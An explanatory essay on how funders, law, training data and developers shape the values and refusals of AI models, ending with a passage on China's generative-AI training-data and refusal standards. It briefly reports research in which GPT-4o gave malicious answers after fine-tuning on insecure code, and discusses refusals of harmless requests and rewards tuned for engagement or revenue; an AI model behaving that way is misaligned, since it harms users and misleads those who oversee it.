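# How the aims of funders shape the values trained into AI systems

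## How a funder's aim could reach a trained model

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict how a passage continues. Its developer then trains it further to answer requests. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Few organisations can pay for the computing power, staff and data themselves, so developers depend on money from funders, who may be owners, investors, customers, advertisers, donors or state sponsors. Investors want a return, advertisers want attention, and a ministry may want a model that writes the national language well and does not insult the head of state.

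Models' answers seem to express values. When a user asks whether a country should stop immigration, one model gives an opinion, another lists arguments, and another declines. Embedded values are stable tendencies in a model's answers, recommendations and refusals that come from training and persist without special instructions. Whether these values reflect funders' aims depends on who can influence the model's development, and at what stage.

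### Funders and their levers

Shareholders elect directors, directors appoint managers, and managers decide how to train the model. But an investor's voting power doesn't always match its financial stake. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed so that the developer of Claude can sell shares to the public, describes a class of shares without votes, held mainly by strategic business partners. The founders' company will have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters but no economic rights, and a trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest, elects the majority of the board. A partner without votes has to rely mainly on what it could withhold, such as further investment or computing power.

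Customers have influence because they can leave. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, pointed out that the company has committed to billions in computing costs while its customers may leave at any time. A developer in that position has good reason to notice what its large customers dislike. Public bodies can also attach conditions to what they buy, called procurement requirements, as United States agencies now do on political bias. Advertisers spend where the audience is, which gives developers a reason to keep people talking to the model. Donors influence which projects exist through the grants they give.

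States can both support and restrain AI firms, and they combine several ways of doing so. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) lists forms of support including subsidies, research money and priority access to chips and energy, and restraints including fines, export controls and compulsory safety checks. A state can also withhold permission to trade. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a post about the company's published rules for model behaviour, lists "Maintain OpenAI's license to operate" as one of three goals, beside empowering users and preventing serious harm. OpenAI says the goals are not direct instructions to the model but should help to resolve ambiguity in the rules. Concern for the company's standing could therefore affect how a rule applies even if the rule does not mention it.

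### The decisions in making a model

Pre-training is the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of SmolLM3, a small open model pre-trained on 11.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers choose this text, giving more weight to sources they regard as good, such as Wikipedia and books, and also selecting for safety and ethical constraints. Most leading models also depend on an automatic quality filter, which learns to tell a sample of good text from a sample of ordinary text and then scores documents. The experiments in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) suggest that such filters help largely by discarding bad text, and that "quality" in this sense is a less reliable notion than the name implies. A model may also judge which text to remove. For one filter in *Shaping capabilities with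 token-level data filtering* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 labeled which documents to drop.

When pre-training data is being chosen, a state sponsor could ask for more of the national press, or an owner could ask to remove an unwelcome archive. But ordinary curation may not change a model's politics much. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled four open pre-training collections and compared the stances in them on eight policy issues. The average correlation between collections was 0.96, although their makers had filtered them differently. A funder who wanted a different slant would probably have to ask for larger changes to the data than ordinary filtering makes.

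Much of post-training, the later training that shapes how a model answers, depends on written guidelines that human workers or other AI models follow when they write or compare answers. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) separates root-level rules from defaults that users, or businesses building on the model, can override. Adding one sentence to such a document, for example on how to describe a disputed border, could affect every rating based on it.

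Developers then choose fine-tuning examples, which are sample requests and answers that the model learns to imitate. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, trained the same base models on two public example sets, WildChat and Alpaca, and tested them with 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. WildChat consists of real conversations with a chatbot, and 72% of the relevant items the researchers sampled were neutral. Alpaca is synthetic, and 67% of its relevant items supported the position at issue. The models' answers shifted toward the stance most common in the set they were trained on. In a small Llama model trained on WildChat, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Yet both sets were mainly meant to teach models to follow instructions.

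Google DeepMind's interpretability team saw a similar pattern in commercial models. It compared the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had gone through only pre-training and fine-tuning. Both versions of each model behaved similarly on safety tests, including in how often they refused harmless requests that looked harmful. The team warns against assuming that the same holds for other model families.

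Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and feedback to increase a score called the reward. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which raters rank answers, a separate reward model learns from the rankings to score any answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A funder could influence the choice of raters, or ask for a score that also counts the time users spend in the conversation, as an advertising business might.

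How far this step changes opinions depends on the data, the method and the starting model. Bhatia and colleagues found that two popular preference sets hardly altered the stances that fine-tuning had established, because the better and worse answers in each pair differed more in style than in values. They then built 9,453 prompts with deliberately opposed answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) on these answers strongly reinforced the preferred stance on immigration when the model already leaned toward it, but otherwise moved the model only part of the way. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifted support by two percentage points at most. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian (2026) found that, among ten public reward models, those built on Meta's Llama favoured the language of agency, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured the language of communion.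 The difference remained when the preference data were identical, so a funder who pays only for new ratings also gets some of the base model's value biases.

Models need specific training to refuse requests. A developer's refusal policy consists of its rules on which requests a model should decline and the training that teaches the model to decline them. The usual measure of the result is the refusal rate, the share of a given set of requests that the model declines. China's content rules push developers toward more refusals, while an army might want fewer. A funder who asks for one small change to a model may also get unintended ones. Earlier research found that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on intentionally insecure computer code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) produced the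 same effect under several other training conditions.

The remaining decisions do not change the trained model. The developer writes a system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before the user's message. It may add an output filter, separate software that blocks or replaces answers. It also agrees on a usage policy with customers, the contractual rules on what they may do with the model. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes how developers now combine safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that one failure does not defeat the whole system. This layering also gives a funder several places to ask for an exception. A large customer could obtain a private system prompt, a looser filter or a contractual exemption.

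### Weights and the software around them

Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and every copy of the model contains them. A refusal trained into the weights reaches every customer in every country, and anyone who downloads the model. If the same refusal comes from a system prompt or an output filter, the developer can remove it in a day and may have applied it to only one customer.

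A model can pass its preferences to models that are not copies of it. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey questions that divide Americans by party, education or religion, then used some of them as teachers for smaller "student" models, a practice known as distillation. The students took on the teachers' preferences even though the teaching material contained no explicit opinion questions, and two of the three students came from different model families. A slant that a funder obtained in one model could therefore appear in another company's product without either company intending it.

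Developers can retrain a model's weights, with uneven success. Liu and colleagues started with eleven models whose answers ranged from wholly Republican to almost wholly Democratic. A second round of fine-tuning on a roughly even mix of opinions balanced all eleven. With DPO, an even mix left the models close to where they had started, and balancing the most slanted ones needed a clear majority of opposing opinions. In some training sequences that included another reinforcement method, GRPO, no mix restored balance.

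Instructions can shift a model's apparent values without any training. In *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (2025), a prompt that named a value and told the model to answer accordingly raised the score for value-aligned answers from 0.57 to 0.83. A person using a chat window therefore cannot tell which values come from the model's weights, because the system prompt and filter also shape the reply. If the developer publishes the weights, a researcher can run the model without that prompt or filter. Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can sometimes also infer what it was trained on. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training on a narrow subject leaves biases from which they could identify the subject.

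### Four causes of one refusal

Suppose a user asks Tern, an invented chat model, whether the invented province of Varne should become independent, and Tern replies that it cannot discuss the matter. Finding where this refusal is encoded in Tern's weights would not show who or what put it there.

A developer could train a model to avoid a topic for money. For example, a telephone company might offer to put Tern on ten million handsets if the assistant stays out of separatist politics, and the developer might then add several hundred polite refusals to the fine-tuning examples. No law requires the refusals, and the developer would remove them if the deal fell through.

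Law could produce the same examples. If a statute forbade any service in the country to publish arguments for secession, then to avoid a fine or the loss of its licence, the developer would train the model to refuse to write them, even if no paying customer there cared.

When a funder owns the company, the request comes from inside it. Tern's main shareholder has mines in Varne and tells the chief executive to keep the model from discussing the subject. The instruction works through the owner's authority over the managers, who may obey it even when it costs the company sales.

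The available text could also have this effect without anyone requesting it. Suppose the developer of Tern, in a hurry, takes its fine-tuning examples from old conversations with another chatbot that habitually avoided politics, and Tern learns the habit. Bhatia and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the neutrality of models trained on WildChat, whose answers came from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model known for neutral, refusal-style replies. Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in all six training sets they examined, by ratios from about 1.7 to 6.3. They also found an average correlation of 0.88 between stances in the data and stances in the models, but stress that this does not establish cause. The content of the training text is not entirely accidental either, since the widest ratio was in a set of fine-tuning examples that somebody had assembled.

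Several of these causes often operate at once. A government may write the statute, hold shares in the developer and buy the product for its schools, and a commercial customer may ask for the refusal only because it fears the statute. To separate the causes, one has to consider each change alone and ask how Tern would answer if the customer left, the legislature repealed the law, the shareholder sold its shares, or the developer used different examples.

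### What would count as evidence

A funder's stated wish is the weakest evidence that its aim reached a trained model. A minister's speech or an investor's letter shows that a funder wants something, but developers ignore some of what funders want.

A written requirement in a contract, a grant agreement or a regulation matters more because someone can enforce it, but it may still produce only paperwork or a filter. Even a developer's own written aims do not automatically shape its models as intended. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, partly because training lags behind the text and partly because models generalise in ways the company did not intend.

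Comparing models gives direct evidence of how they behave. If models whose developers depend on a particular funder refuse a question that other models answer, the funder is a plausible cause. But such models usually differ in many other ways, including language, training text and base model. Christian's reward models diverged even when trained on the same preference data, and a funder's wishes aren't needed to explain that.

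A change in a model's behavior after a requirement takes effect is better evidence, because the developer's earlier model provides a comparison. Suppose Tern answered the question about Varne in March, the contract took effect in April, and the June version declined to answer. Developers change many things between versions, so the evidence is stronger if rival models whose developers had no such contract kept answering, and if the June model still declines when run without its system prompt.

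The strongest evidence of cause comes from controlled training experiments, in which researchers change one ingredient and hold the rest fixed, so they can attribute any shift in the model to that change. Liu and colleagues trained models on eleven versions of the same training set, varying the share of one group's opinions from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points. The models generally became more lopsided than the data on questions whose substance the training had covered, and moved less far in the same direction on questions it had not covered.

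An experiment of this kind shows how a decision would affect a model, but it cannot show that a funder caused a company to make that decision. Showing that requires company records, such as a contract clause, a changed guideline or a dated revision to the training set, and developers rarely publish such records.

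## Four views on whether funders decide a model's values

People who argue about funders' influence lack company records that would settle the question, so they rely on comparisons with other industries, the rules that developers publish, and what each party stands to gain. One view is that whoever pays for a product ends up shaping it. A second is that law and the text available for training explain most of a model's values, and a third is that developers choose those values themselves. The fourth view is about what should happen, and its supporters want some funders, above all elected governments, to make the final decision.

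### Whoever pays shapes the product

Brin and Page (1998) gave an early version of this argument as doctoral students at Stanford University, shortly before they founded Google. Their paper, *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, described a prototype of Google and included an appendix on advertising, then the main source of income for commercial search engines. They expected search engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers".

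They argued from two cases that advertising income can reward poor answers. A search for "cellular phone" on their prototype returned, near the top, a study of how phone calls distract drivers. The study ranked high because PageRank, their method of estimating a page's importance from the links to it, rated it as important. An engine that sold phone advertisements would have had trouble justifying that result to its advertisers. They had also noticed that a search for a large airline's name on a major search engine did not return the airline's homepage. The airline had bought an expensive advertisement linked to that search, which an engine that returned the homepage might not have sold.

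The argument also depends on how much of the bias users can see. OpenText, a search company, reportedly sold places at the top of its results, which caused an uproar, and it did not survive as a search engine. But Brin and Page thought the market would tolerate subtler bias, such as ranking friendly companies slightly higher and their competitors slightly lower. Even experts found search engines hard to evaluate. A chat model is probably harder still, because it gives the user one answer and no list of alternatives.

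The appendix is a prediction backed by a few anecdotes. The students' own project shows that funders differ in how much they care about particular answers. Its funders included the National Science Foundation, NASA and DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency). None of these agencies stood to gain from where a page about phones ranked, but a company selling phones did. Funders have the strongest reason to interfere when their return depends on individual answers.

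Brin and Page relied on anecdotes, but medical researchers have measured how study results vary with sponsorship. The 2017 Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other sponsors. A risk ratio is how often something happened in the industry-sponsored group divided by how often it happened in the other group, so 1 means no difference.

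| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on efficacy | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions that agree with results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If 50 of every 100 independently sponsored trials favoured a drug, a ratio of 1.27 would mean about 64 of every 100 industry-sponsored trials did. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy and low for conclusions. The interval for harms is too wide to show a clear difference in either direction.

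The sponsored trials did better on blinding, which keeps patients or researchers from knowing who receives the treatment, and Cochrane found no difference on several other standard checks. The reviewers concluded that the usual tools for assessing bias could not explain the industry's advantage. By analogy, a language model could pass every ordinary test of accuracy and safety and still be biased toward a funder.

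Sismondo (2021), in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, offers an explanation: "Funding is rarely just funding." Roughly 70 to 75% of what drug companies spend on trials goes to contract research organisations, and the rest goes to independent researchers as grants. The companies and their contractors choose the comparison drug, dose, patients and trial length, then analyse the data and draft the article. They can also leave a disappointing trial unpublished. More recent figures fit this account. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials funded by industry alone (92%) and in 85 of 106 with mixed funding (80%). Some of that gap may not be due to company influence, since a company may be more willing to pay the full cost of testing a drug it already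 expects to work.

If Sismondo is right, the medical parallel applies best to funders who take part in the work, such as an owner who appoints the managers or a ministry that supplies training data, and much less to a customer who buys access to a finished model. AI researchers also can't make the comparison behind the medical figures, because there is no large group of leading models whose developers had disinterested funders.

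Varma (2026), in *Corporate Influence as the Modern ‘Thought Police’ of AI Research*, argues that companies control AI research "not through prohibition, but through design". The United States government spent 1.86% of GDP on research and development in 1964 but only 0.63% in 2022, when private money made up more than 70% of the national total. Companies working on LLMs received nearly $34 billion in 2024, far more than those applying AI to health care, education or robotics. Researchers go where the salaries and computing power are, so topics without a commercial payoff, such as environmental uses of AI, get little attention. Varma's evidence helps explain why so much money went into LLMs, but not why one of them gives a particular answer about immigration.

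*The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a critical report for the Brennan Center for Justice, describes agreements worth up to $800 million in total under which OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google develop military applications of their models. Yet most of the influence it documents runs from the industry to the Pentagon. Palantir, a data analytics contractor, spent $4.4 million on lobbying in 2025, about double its 2020 spending. The Army also made executives from Palantir, Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab lieutenant colonels in its reserve to advise on AI strategy, which lets suppliers help decide what the military needs rather than simply take its orders.

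### Law and the available text do the work

A developer's funding might predict little about its model's values once one knows where the developer operates and which language dominates the training text. Two companies in the same country face the same courts and regulators, whether their money comes from advertisers or a pension fund. Both have also collected many of the same web pages.

Much of the argument about law comes from Singh and Reuel, although they do not go this far and their subject is power, not models' values. They write that a state can ban foreign AI tools, restrict the collection of training data, require companies to keep citizens' data inside the country, and cut off electricity. These powers apply to every developer in the territory, whereas an investor can only withdraw its own money, which the developer may be able to replace.

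Developers acknowledge the difference in their own rules. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) promised that no customisation or localisation of ChatGPT or its other consumer products would override any principle above the weakest level of its rules. It made one exception, for "legal compliance", which a legislature can create by passing a law but a customer cannot buy. It also promised to be open about significant changes that local laws required. It encouraged business customers to follow the same principles but did not oblige them to.

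The argument about text rests on two findings. Ceron and colleagues found nearly the same political stances in training collections assembled by different organisations, and Christian found that reward models kept the leanings of their base models. If those results hold widely, a developer inherits many opinions before any funder asks for anything. A government can also change the text without approaching a developer, by closing newspapers or filling the web with its own text. A study in *Nature* examines state media's influence on models.

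But money also influences law. Toh and Ayoub report that AI investors and companies created a political fund called Leading the Future in August 2025 to oppose candidates who want to slow the deployment of AI. Singh and Reuel add that companies can move, or threaten to move, to countries with weaker rules. A developer's choice of jurisdiction is therefore partly a business decision that its funders may influence.

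Governments can also use money to influence people where their laws do not apply. Varma cites press reports that British universities depend so heavily on fees from Chinese students that academics and administrators avoid sensitive subjects. Chinese law does not bind a lecturer in Britain, but the university could lose the fees. An AI developer with a large foreign market could avoid sensitive subjects for the same reason, and anyone who looked only at its home country's laws would miss the cause.

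Law and language do not explain every difference between models either. Bhatia and colleagues gave the same base models two different sets of English examples and got different stances on immigration. The person who chooses between such sets usually works for the developer.

### Developers decide

OpenAI and Anthropic both claim that role openly. OpenAI announced the current version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. This version groups the company's rules under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the document, sets boundaries and trains models to respect them. Businesses direct their own applications inside those boundaries, and users direct the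 model's work. Investors and advertisers have no separate role in this arrangement.

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it writes the rules for its models. Any employee can comment or propose a change, dozens have contributed text, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves each update. The rules usually describe behaviour that the company expects from its models within about three months, and it publishes tests of how well the models follow them. A developer that only passed on its funders' wishes would have little reason to give outsiders a way to check whether its models follow its rules.

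Some of the rules also appear to cost the company money. Under the heading "No other objectives", the October 2025 version forbids the model to pursue revenue for OpenAI. In the example, a free-plan user who is short of money asks about upgrading, and the approved answer is that the free plan may be enough. OpenAI has also promised not to train for revenue or for time that users spend without benefit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. But he complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, and so do not teach the model or the reader what to do in difficult cases. Conflicts between users' interests and funders' would often be difficult cases.

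Anthropic calls its equivalent document a constitution. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the character and behaviour the company intends for Claude, and write that the document's content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses the document to produce synthetic training data and rank responses, and that it includes absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make biological weapons.

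Some outside evidence suggests that the model learned this text in training. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts that Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its values, although the description was not in its system prompt. Askell then confirmed that Anthropic had used the document in training. The version Anthropic later published runs to more than 35,000 tokens, over ten times the length of that model's published system prompt. The episode shows that a developer can train a model on a detailed statement of values thoroughly enough for the model to reproduce the text, though a model may still break a rule it can recite.

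Developers can also turn customers away, as Anthropic did when it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. And they have ordinary users to consider. OpenAI gives businesses that build on its models wide latitude, trusting that those who restrict their users too much "will be less competitive in an open market". By the same reasoning, some ChatGPT users would presumably leave if it began to favour an investor's companies.

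They would have to notice first, and Brin and Page's point about subtle bias counts against relying on reputation. Published rules help only readers who can follow them. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany objects to Anthropic's assumption that the public will not want to study the details. He argues that if the company thought its document was inaccessible to users, it should have written a version that suited them better. OpenAI says that the public Model Spec may leave out some details but is fully consistent with the behaviour it intends.

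Readers also cannot tell from the documents how independent their writers were. Legal, communications and global affairs staff all contribute to OpenAI's rules, and part of their job is to foresee what courts, journalists and governments might do to the company. An employee can likewise foresee an investor's objection and drop a sentence before the investor sees it. The finished document would look the same as one written without the investor in mind. The published rules are therefore good evidence of who writes them, but much weaker evidence of whose interests the writers considered.

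### Some funders ought to decide

The Pentagon's leaders have argued that a supplier should not decide what the armed forces may do. Toh and Ayoub quote the department's demand to be "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, held to that position against Anthropic. The case for this position rests on accountability. Voters choose the government, a legislature makes the law and courts interpret it, but voters neither elect the managers of an AI company nor can remove them. If those managers forbid something the law allows, they have made public policy without public authority.

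OpenAI shares part of this concern. It says it does not train models to choose which instructions to obey based on their own view of what is good for society, because the company would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It prefers models that follow a published order of authority, even when some people dislike the result in a particular case.

Similarly, citizens who fund a national model through their taxes might reasonably expect to settle its values through their representatives, much as they settle what public schools teach. Varma thinks public money is more often in line with the public interest than corporate money is. But she wants it to protect independent research, which is different from letting a ministry choose a model's answers. She also observes that public agencies increasingly match their grants to the priorities of private companies. Public funding therefore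 does not guarantee that the public's wishes guide the work.

The main reply is that a government in office is not the public. Several anonymous readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten develop this reply in *All Lawful Use*, a guest post about the Pentagon's terms. They argue that "lawful" covers a great deal that no legislature has deliberately approved. They are not lawyers, but they consulted an expert in national security law.

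Surveillance is their main example. An American agency may buy data about citizens from private companies and analyse it in bulk, with few enforceable exceptions apart from certain kinds of phone location data. The cost of reading millions of messages used to limit this, but AI removes that limit. An agency could have a model search a large database and score every citizen for presumed loyalty, and according to the post, current law would allow it.

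The writers found that the specific rules on autonomous weapons come from the Pentagon. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate", and the department can rewrite the directive at any time. A supplier that agrees to all lawful uses may therefore be agreeing to whatever its customer later decides to permit. The writers add that soldiers sometimes refuse illegal orders, which gives a would-be strongman reason to be careful, and that a force of obedient machines would remove this check.

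Elected representatives also cannot always see what the executive is doing. Toh and Ayoub report that the Pentagon often hides basic information about its AI systems from Congress, including how safe and effective they are. *All Lawful Use* describes how President George W. Bush's lawyers claimed he had inherent power to authorise the bulk collection of phone and internet records without warrants. Many Justice Department officials threatened to resign, and Congress eventually ended the programme by statute. Until then, a supplier that objected would have been resisting the president's interpretation of the law rather than a choice that voters had knowingly made.

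This reply weakens the government's claim to speak for the public, but a legally doubtful demand doesn't make the company's refusal any more democratic. Legislation could settle whether particular uses are allowed, such as the bulk analysis of purchased data, and would bind both the government and the company. OpenAI collects public comments on its rules and has sought what it calls democratic inputs, although it still decides what to do with them.

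How much influence a funder should have may also depend on what it wants to change. A new government can cancel a contract or rewrite a usage policy. Changes to a model's weights are harder to reverse, because other people may have copied the weights and, as Liu and colleagues found, retraining does not always restore balance. If an elected government trained its preferences into a public model, people could still be using the model with those preferences after that government lost office.

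### Where the views are compatible

The four views conflict much less when each is stated modestly. Singh and Reuel argue against treating the relationship between states and AI companies as zero-sum. A company may help a state while lobbying against its rules. Similarly, funders, lawmakers and developers can all influence the same model.

All four influences could shape Tern, the invented chat model. The company needs investors' money to build it. Web text is the first source of the opinions in its answers, a statute rules out certain answers, and the developer's staff write the guidelines for everything else. If an elected government later asked for a version that refused fewer requests, people who agreed on this history could still disagree about whether the government should get it.

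The views conflict when someone claims that one influence is enough to explain the rest. Anyone who thinks money decides a model's values has to explain why developers publish rules against seeking revenue. Anyone who thinks law and text are enough has to explain why models from the same country differ, and anyone who believes in developers' independence has to show that developers would keep their rules if an important funder objected.

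### Questions that divide them

State rules may change a model's weights or only add a filter. If a model still avoids a forbidden subject without its filter and system prompt, researchers then need to find out whether the cause is the law or the text available for training.

It is harder to establish whether funding matters apart from law and training data. A test would compare models from developers that have different funders but work under the same laws and use similar training data. If the models gave much the same political answers, the source of the money would look unimportant. State funding is hard to test this way, because the government that pays for a model often also writes the laws and controls some of the press.

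Purchase terms may change a supplier's documents without changing its models. In 2021 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, began asking suppliers to fill in worksheets on responsible AI. Toh and Ayoub report that the unit's own review the next year found that suppliers tended to leave out even basic details of how their algorithms worked, and that the Pentagon lacked the staff and tools to check. Suppliers can meet a condition like this by completing a form and leaving the model as it was. Those who want elected governments to set a model's values would therefore need tests as well as contracts.

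It is also unclear whether military buyers get different models. A developer could relax its usage policy but deliver the same weights everyone else uses, and any trained refusals would remain. If it instead trained a separate version to refuse less, the customer's wishes would have affected the weights, though perhaps only in that customer's copy. *All Lawful Use* raises the same uncertainty about OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. The paper says it is unclear how OpenAI would enforce its limits unless the agreement lets it keep technical safeguards that block some lawful uses, and OpenAI had not published a clause allowing this.

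Showing an advertisement beside an answer does not change the model, so advertising can shape a model's values only if it influences training. Brin and Page's warning would apply to embedded values if a developer chose training examples or rewards partly by how much money the resulting answers earned. A rule against seeking revenue is also easier to follow while advertising brings in little.

Finally, owners may be able to steer a model directly. They can give orders, while customers can only make requests, so owners are the funders most like the drug company that runs its own trial. But staff may resist an order, or carry it out only in the system prompt. If one person both owns and runs the company, the claims that developers decide and that funders decide may describe the same event.

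## China's rules for training data and refusals

China regulates both the models that companies train and the services through which the public uses them. The rules are law, so developers must follow them whether their money comes from a ministry, private investors or subscribers. Some requirements cover training data and the model's own answers, while others cover keyword filters, monitoring staff and the accounts of users who ask for forbidden material. When a Chinese chatbot declines to discuss a protest, the refusal could therefore come from its weights, the software around them, or both.

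### From the 2023 measures to the 2025 standards

In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), say the measures extend an older system in which the state sets limits on speech and makes technology companies enforce them. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability.

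Article 17 requires a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC before release. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had done so, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. The CAC can fine companies or shut them down. The Measures also require companies to prevent illegal content by screening and by retraining their models, so an output filter alone would not be enough to comply.

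The Measures give few technical details. TC260, a national standards committee, supplied them in February 2024 in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), which sets numerical thresholds and requires companies to submit an assessment report when they file. If a company assesses itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal review must sign the report.

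A draft national standard followed in May 2024, and the final version, GB/T 45654-2025, appeared on 25 April 2025. Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) took effect on 1 November 2025, alongside companion standards on data annotation and on pre-training and fine-tuning data. A May 2026 translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, still presented this text as the final standard. Some of the companies that must follow the standard helped to draft it, including Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

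The standard has a weaker legal status than the Measures. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's explainer on the 2024 draft, noted that the draft was only a "recommended standard", which does not bind companies by itself. The final version has the same status. But developers must show the authorities how they comply with the Measures, and the standard describes the documents they must submit. Bit Wise therefore expected that it might become binding in practice.

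The 2024 document listed the duty to refuse certain questions among the rules for serving users. The 2025 standard lists it under the safety of the model's output, which applies the duty more clearly to the model. The standard also moves the numerical limits on refusals, and the required sizes of keyword lists and question banks, from the main text to an appendix of reference methods, making these numbers formally less binding.

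### Choosing and filtering the training data

Before collecting text from a website, data supplier or public dataset, a developer must check a random sample of it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the developer must not collect from that source. After collection, the developer must check again and leave out any source that fails. "Illegal and unhealthy" mainly covers 29 kinds of risk, from inciting people to overthrow the socialist system to age discrimination and disclosing trade secrets.

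The limit applies to the source as a whole. Suppose a developer samples 100 articles from a foreign newspaper and finds six that criticise the Communist Party in ways the rules forbid. The developer then has to exclude the whole newspaper, including its football reports and recipes. Excluding whole sources could change the training text more than the ordinary quality filters that Ceron and colleagues studied, which barely changed the balance of political stances.

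Developers must also filter all the data they keep, using keywords, automatic classifiers or human checks. The appendix suggests that an assessor review at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and allow prohibited content in no more than 4% of them. An automatic check of at least a tenth of the data should find such content in no more than 2%. Developers who use foreign data must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, but the standard gives no ratio.

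Rules on training data can affect a model only through its weights. It is uncertain whether companies follow these rules. Bit Wise cites an anonymous technology worker in Beijing who argued that companies may use forbidden data and hide it from regulators. Several Chinese lawyers said that the rules on tracing data to its source are hard to enforce. CSET's editors doubt that the state can enforce the stricter measures in an industry where companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

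Developers also have a commercial reason to prefer filters. In an April 2024 article that Bit Wise quotes, Alibaba asked for looser control over training data and suggested restricting output more instead. Good training text is scarce, and a company that removes a source loses everything the model could have learned from it. An output filter blocks the unwanted answer and lets the developer keep the text.

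Developers that follow the standard change the model's weights to make its answers safer. During training, they must treat the safety of those answers as one of the main measures of quality. The standard suggests methods such as fine-tuning on specially annotated safety examples, each of which at least one reviewer must approve. If monitoring reveals a problem after release, the developer must improve the model through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other methods.

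### Keyword lists and test questions

Appendix B describes a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries, which developers should update at least once a week. It must cover 17 risks. Eight are violations of core socialist values and need at least 200 keywords each, while the other nine are kinds of discrimination and need at least 100 each. These minimums add up to 2,500 keywords, so developers choose how to distribute the other 7,500.

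Developers use the same keywords to clean training data and to monitor live conversations. The standard requires them to check what users type and to suspend service to those who repeatedly enter illegal or unhealthy material. An assistant that runs on a phone must have its own safety module, which checks answers against keywords and receives new lists when the phone connects to the internet. Political instructions can change in a day, and a keyword list that is updated weekly can reflect them sooner than a retrained model can. Filters will therefore often block a newly forbidden subject before the model is trained to avoid it, and the model may never be trained to do so.

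A separate bank of at least 2,000 test questions covers all 31 risks in the standard, which are the 29 that apply to training data plus inaccurate and unreliable content in sensitive fields. Developers should update the bank every month. An assessor draws at least 1,000 questions and checks whether the answers contain any of the risks. The standard's main text and appendix both require at least 90% of the answers to be free of them.

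The standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing. An output filter therefore cannot help a model pass this test if it gives too many forbidden answers. But the definition does not exclude a system prompt, which influences the answer before the model produces it. A developer could pass through a combination of training and careful instructions.

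### The paired refusal tests

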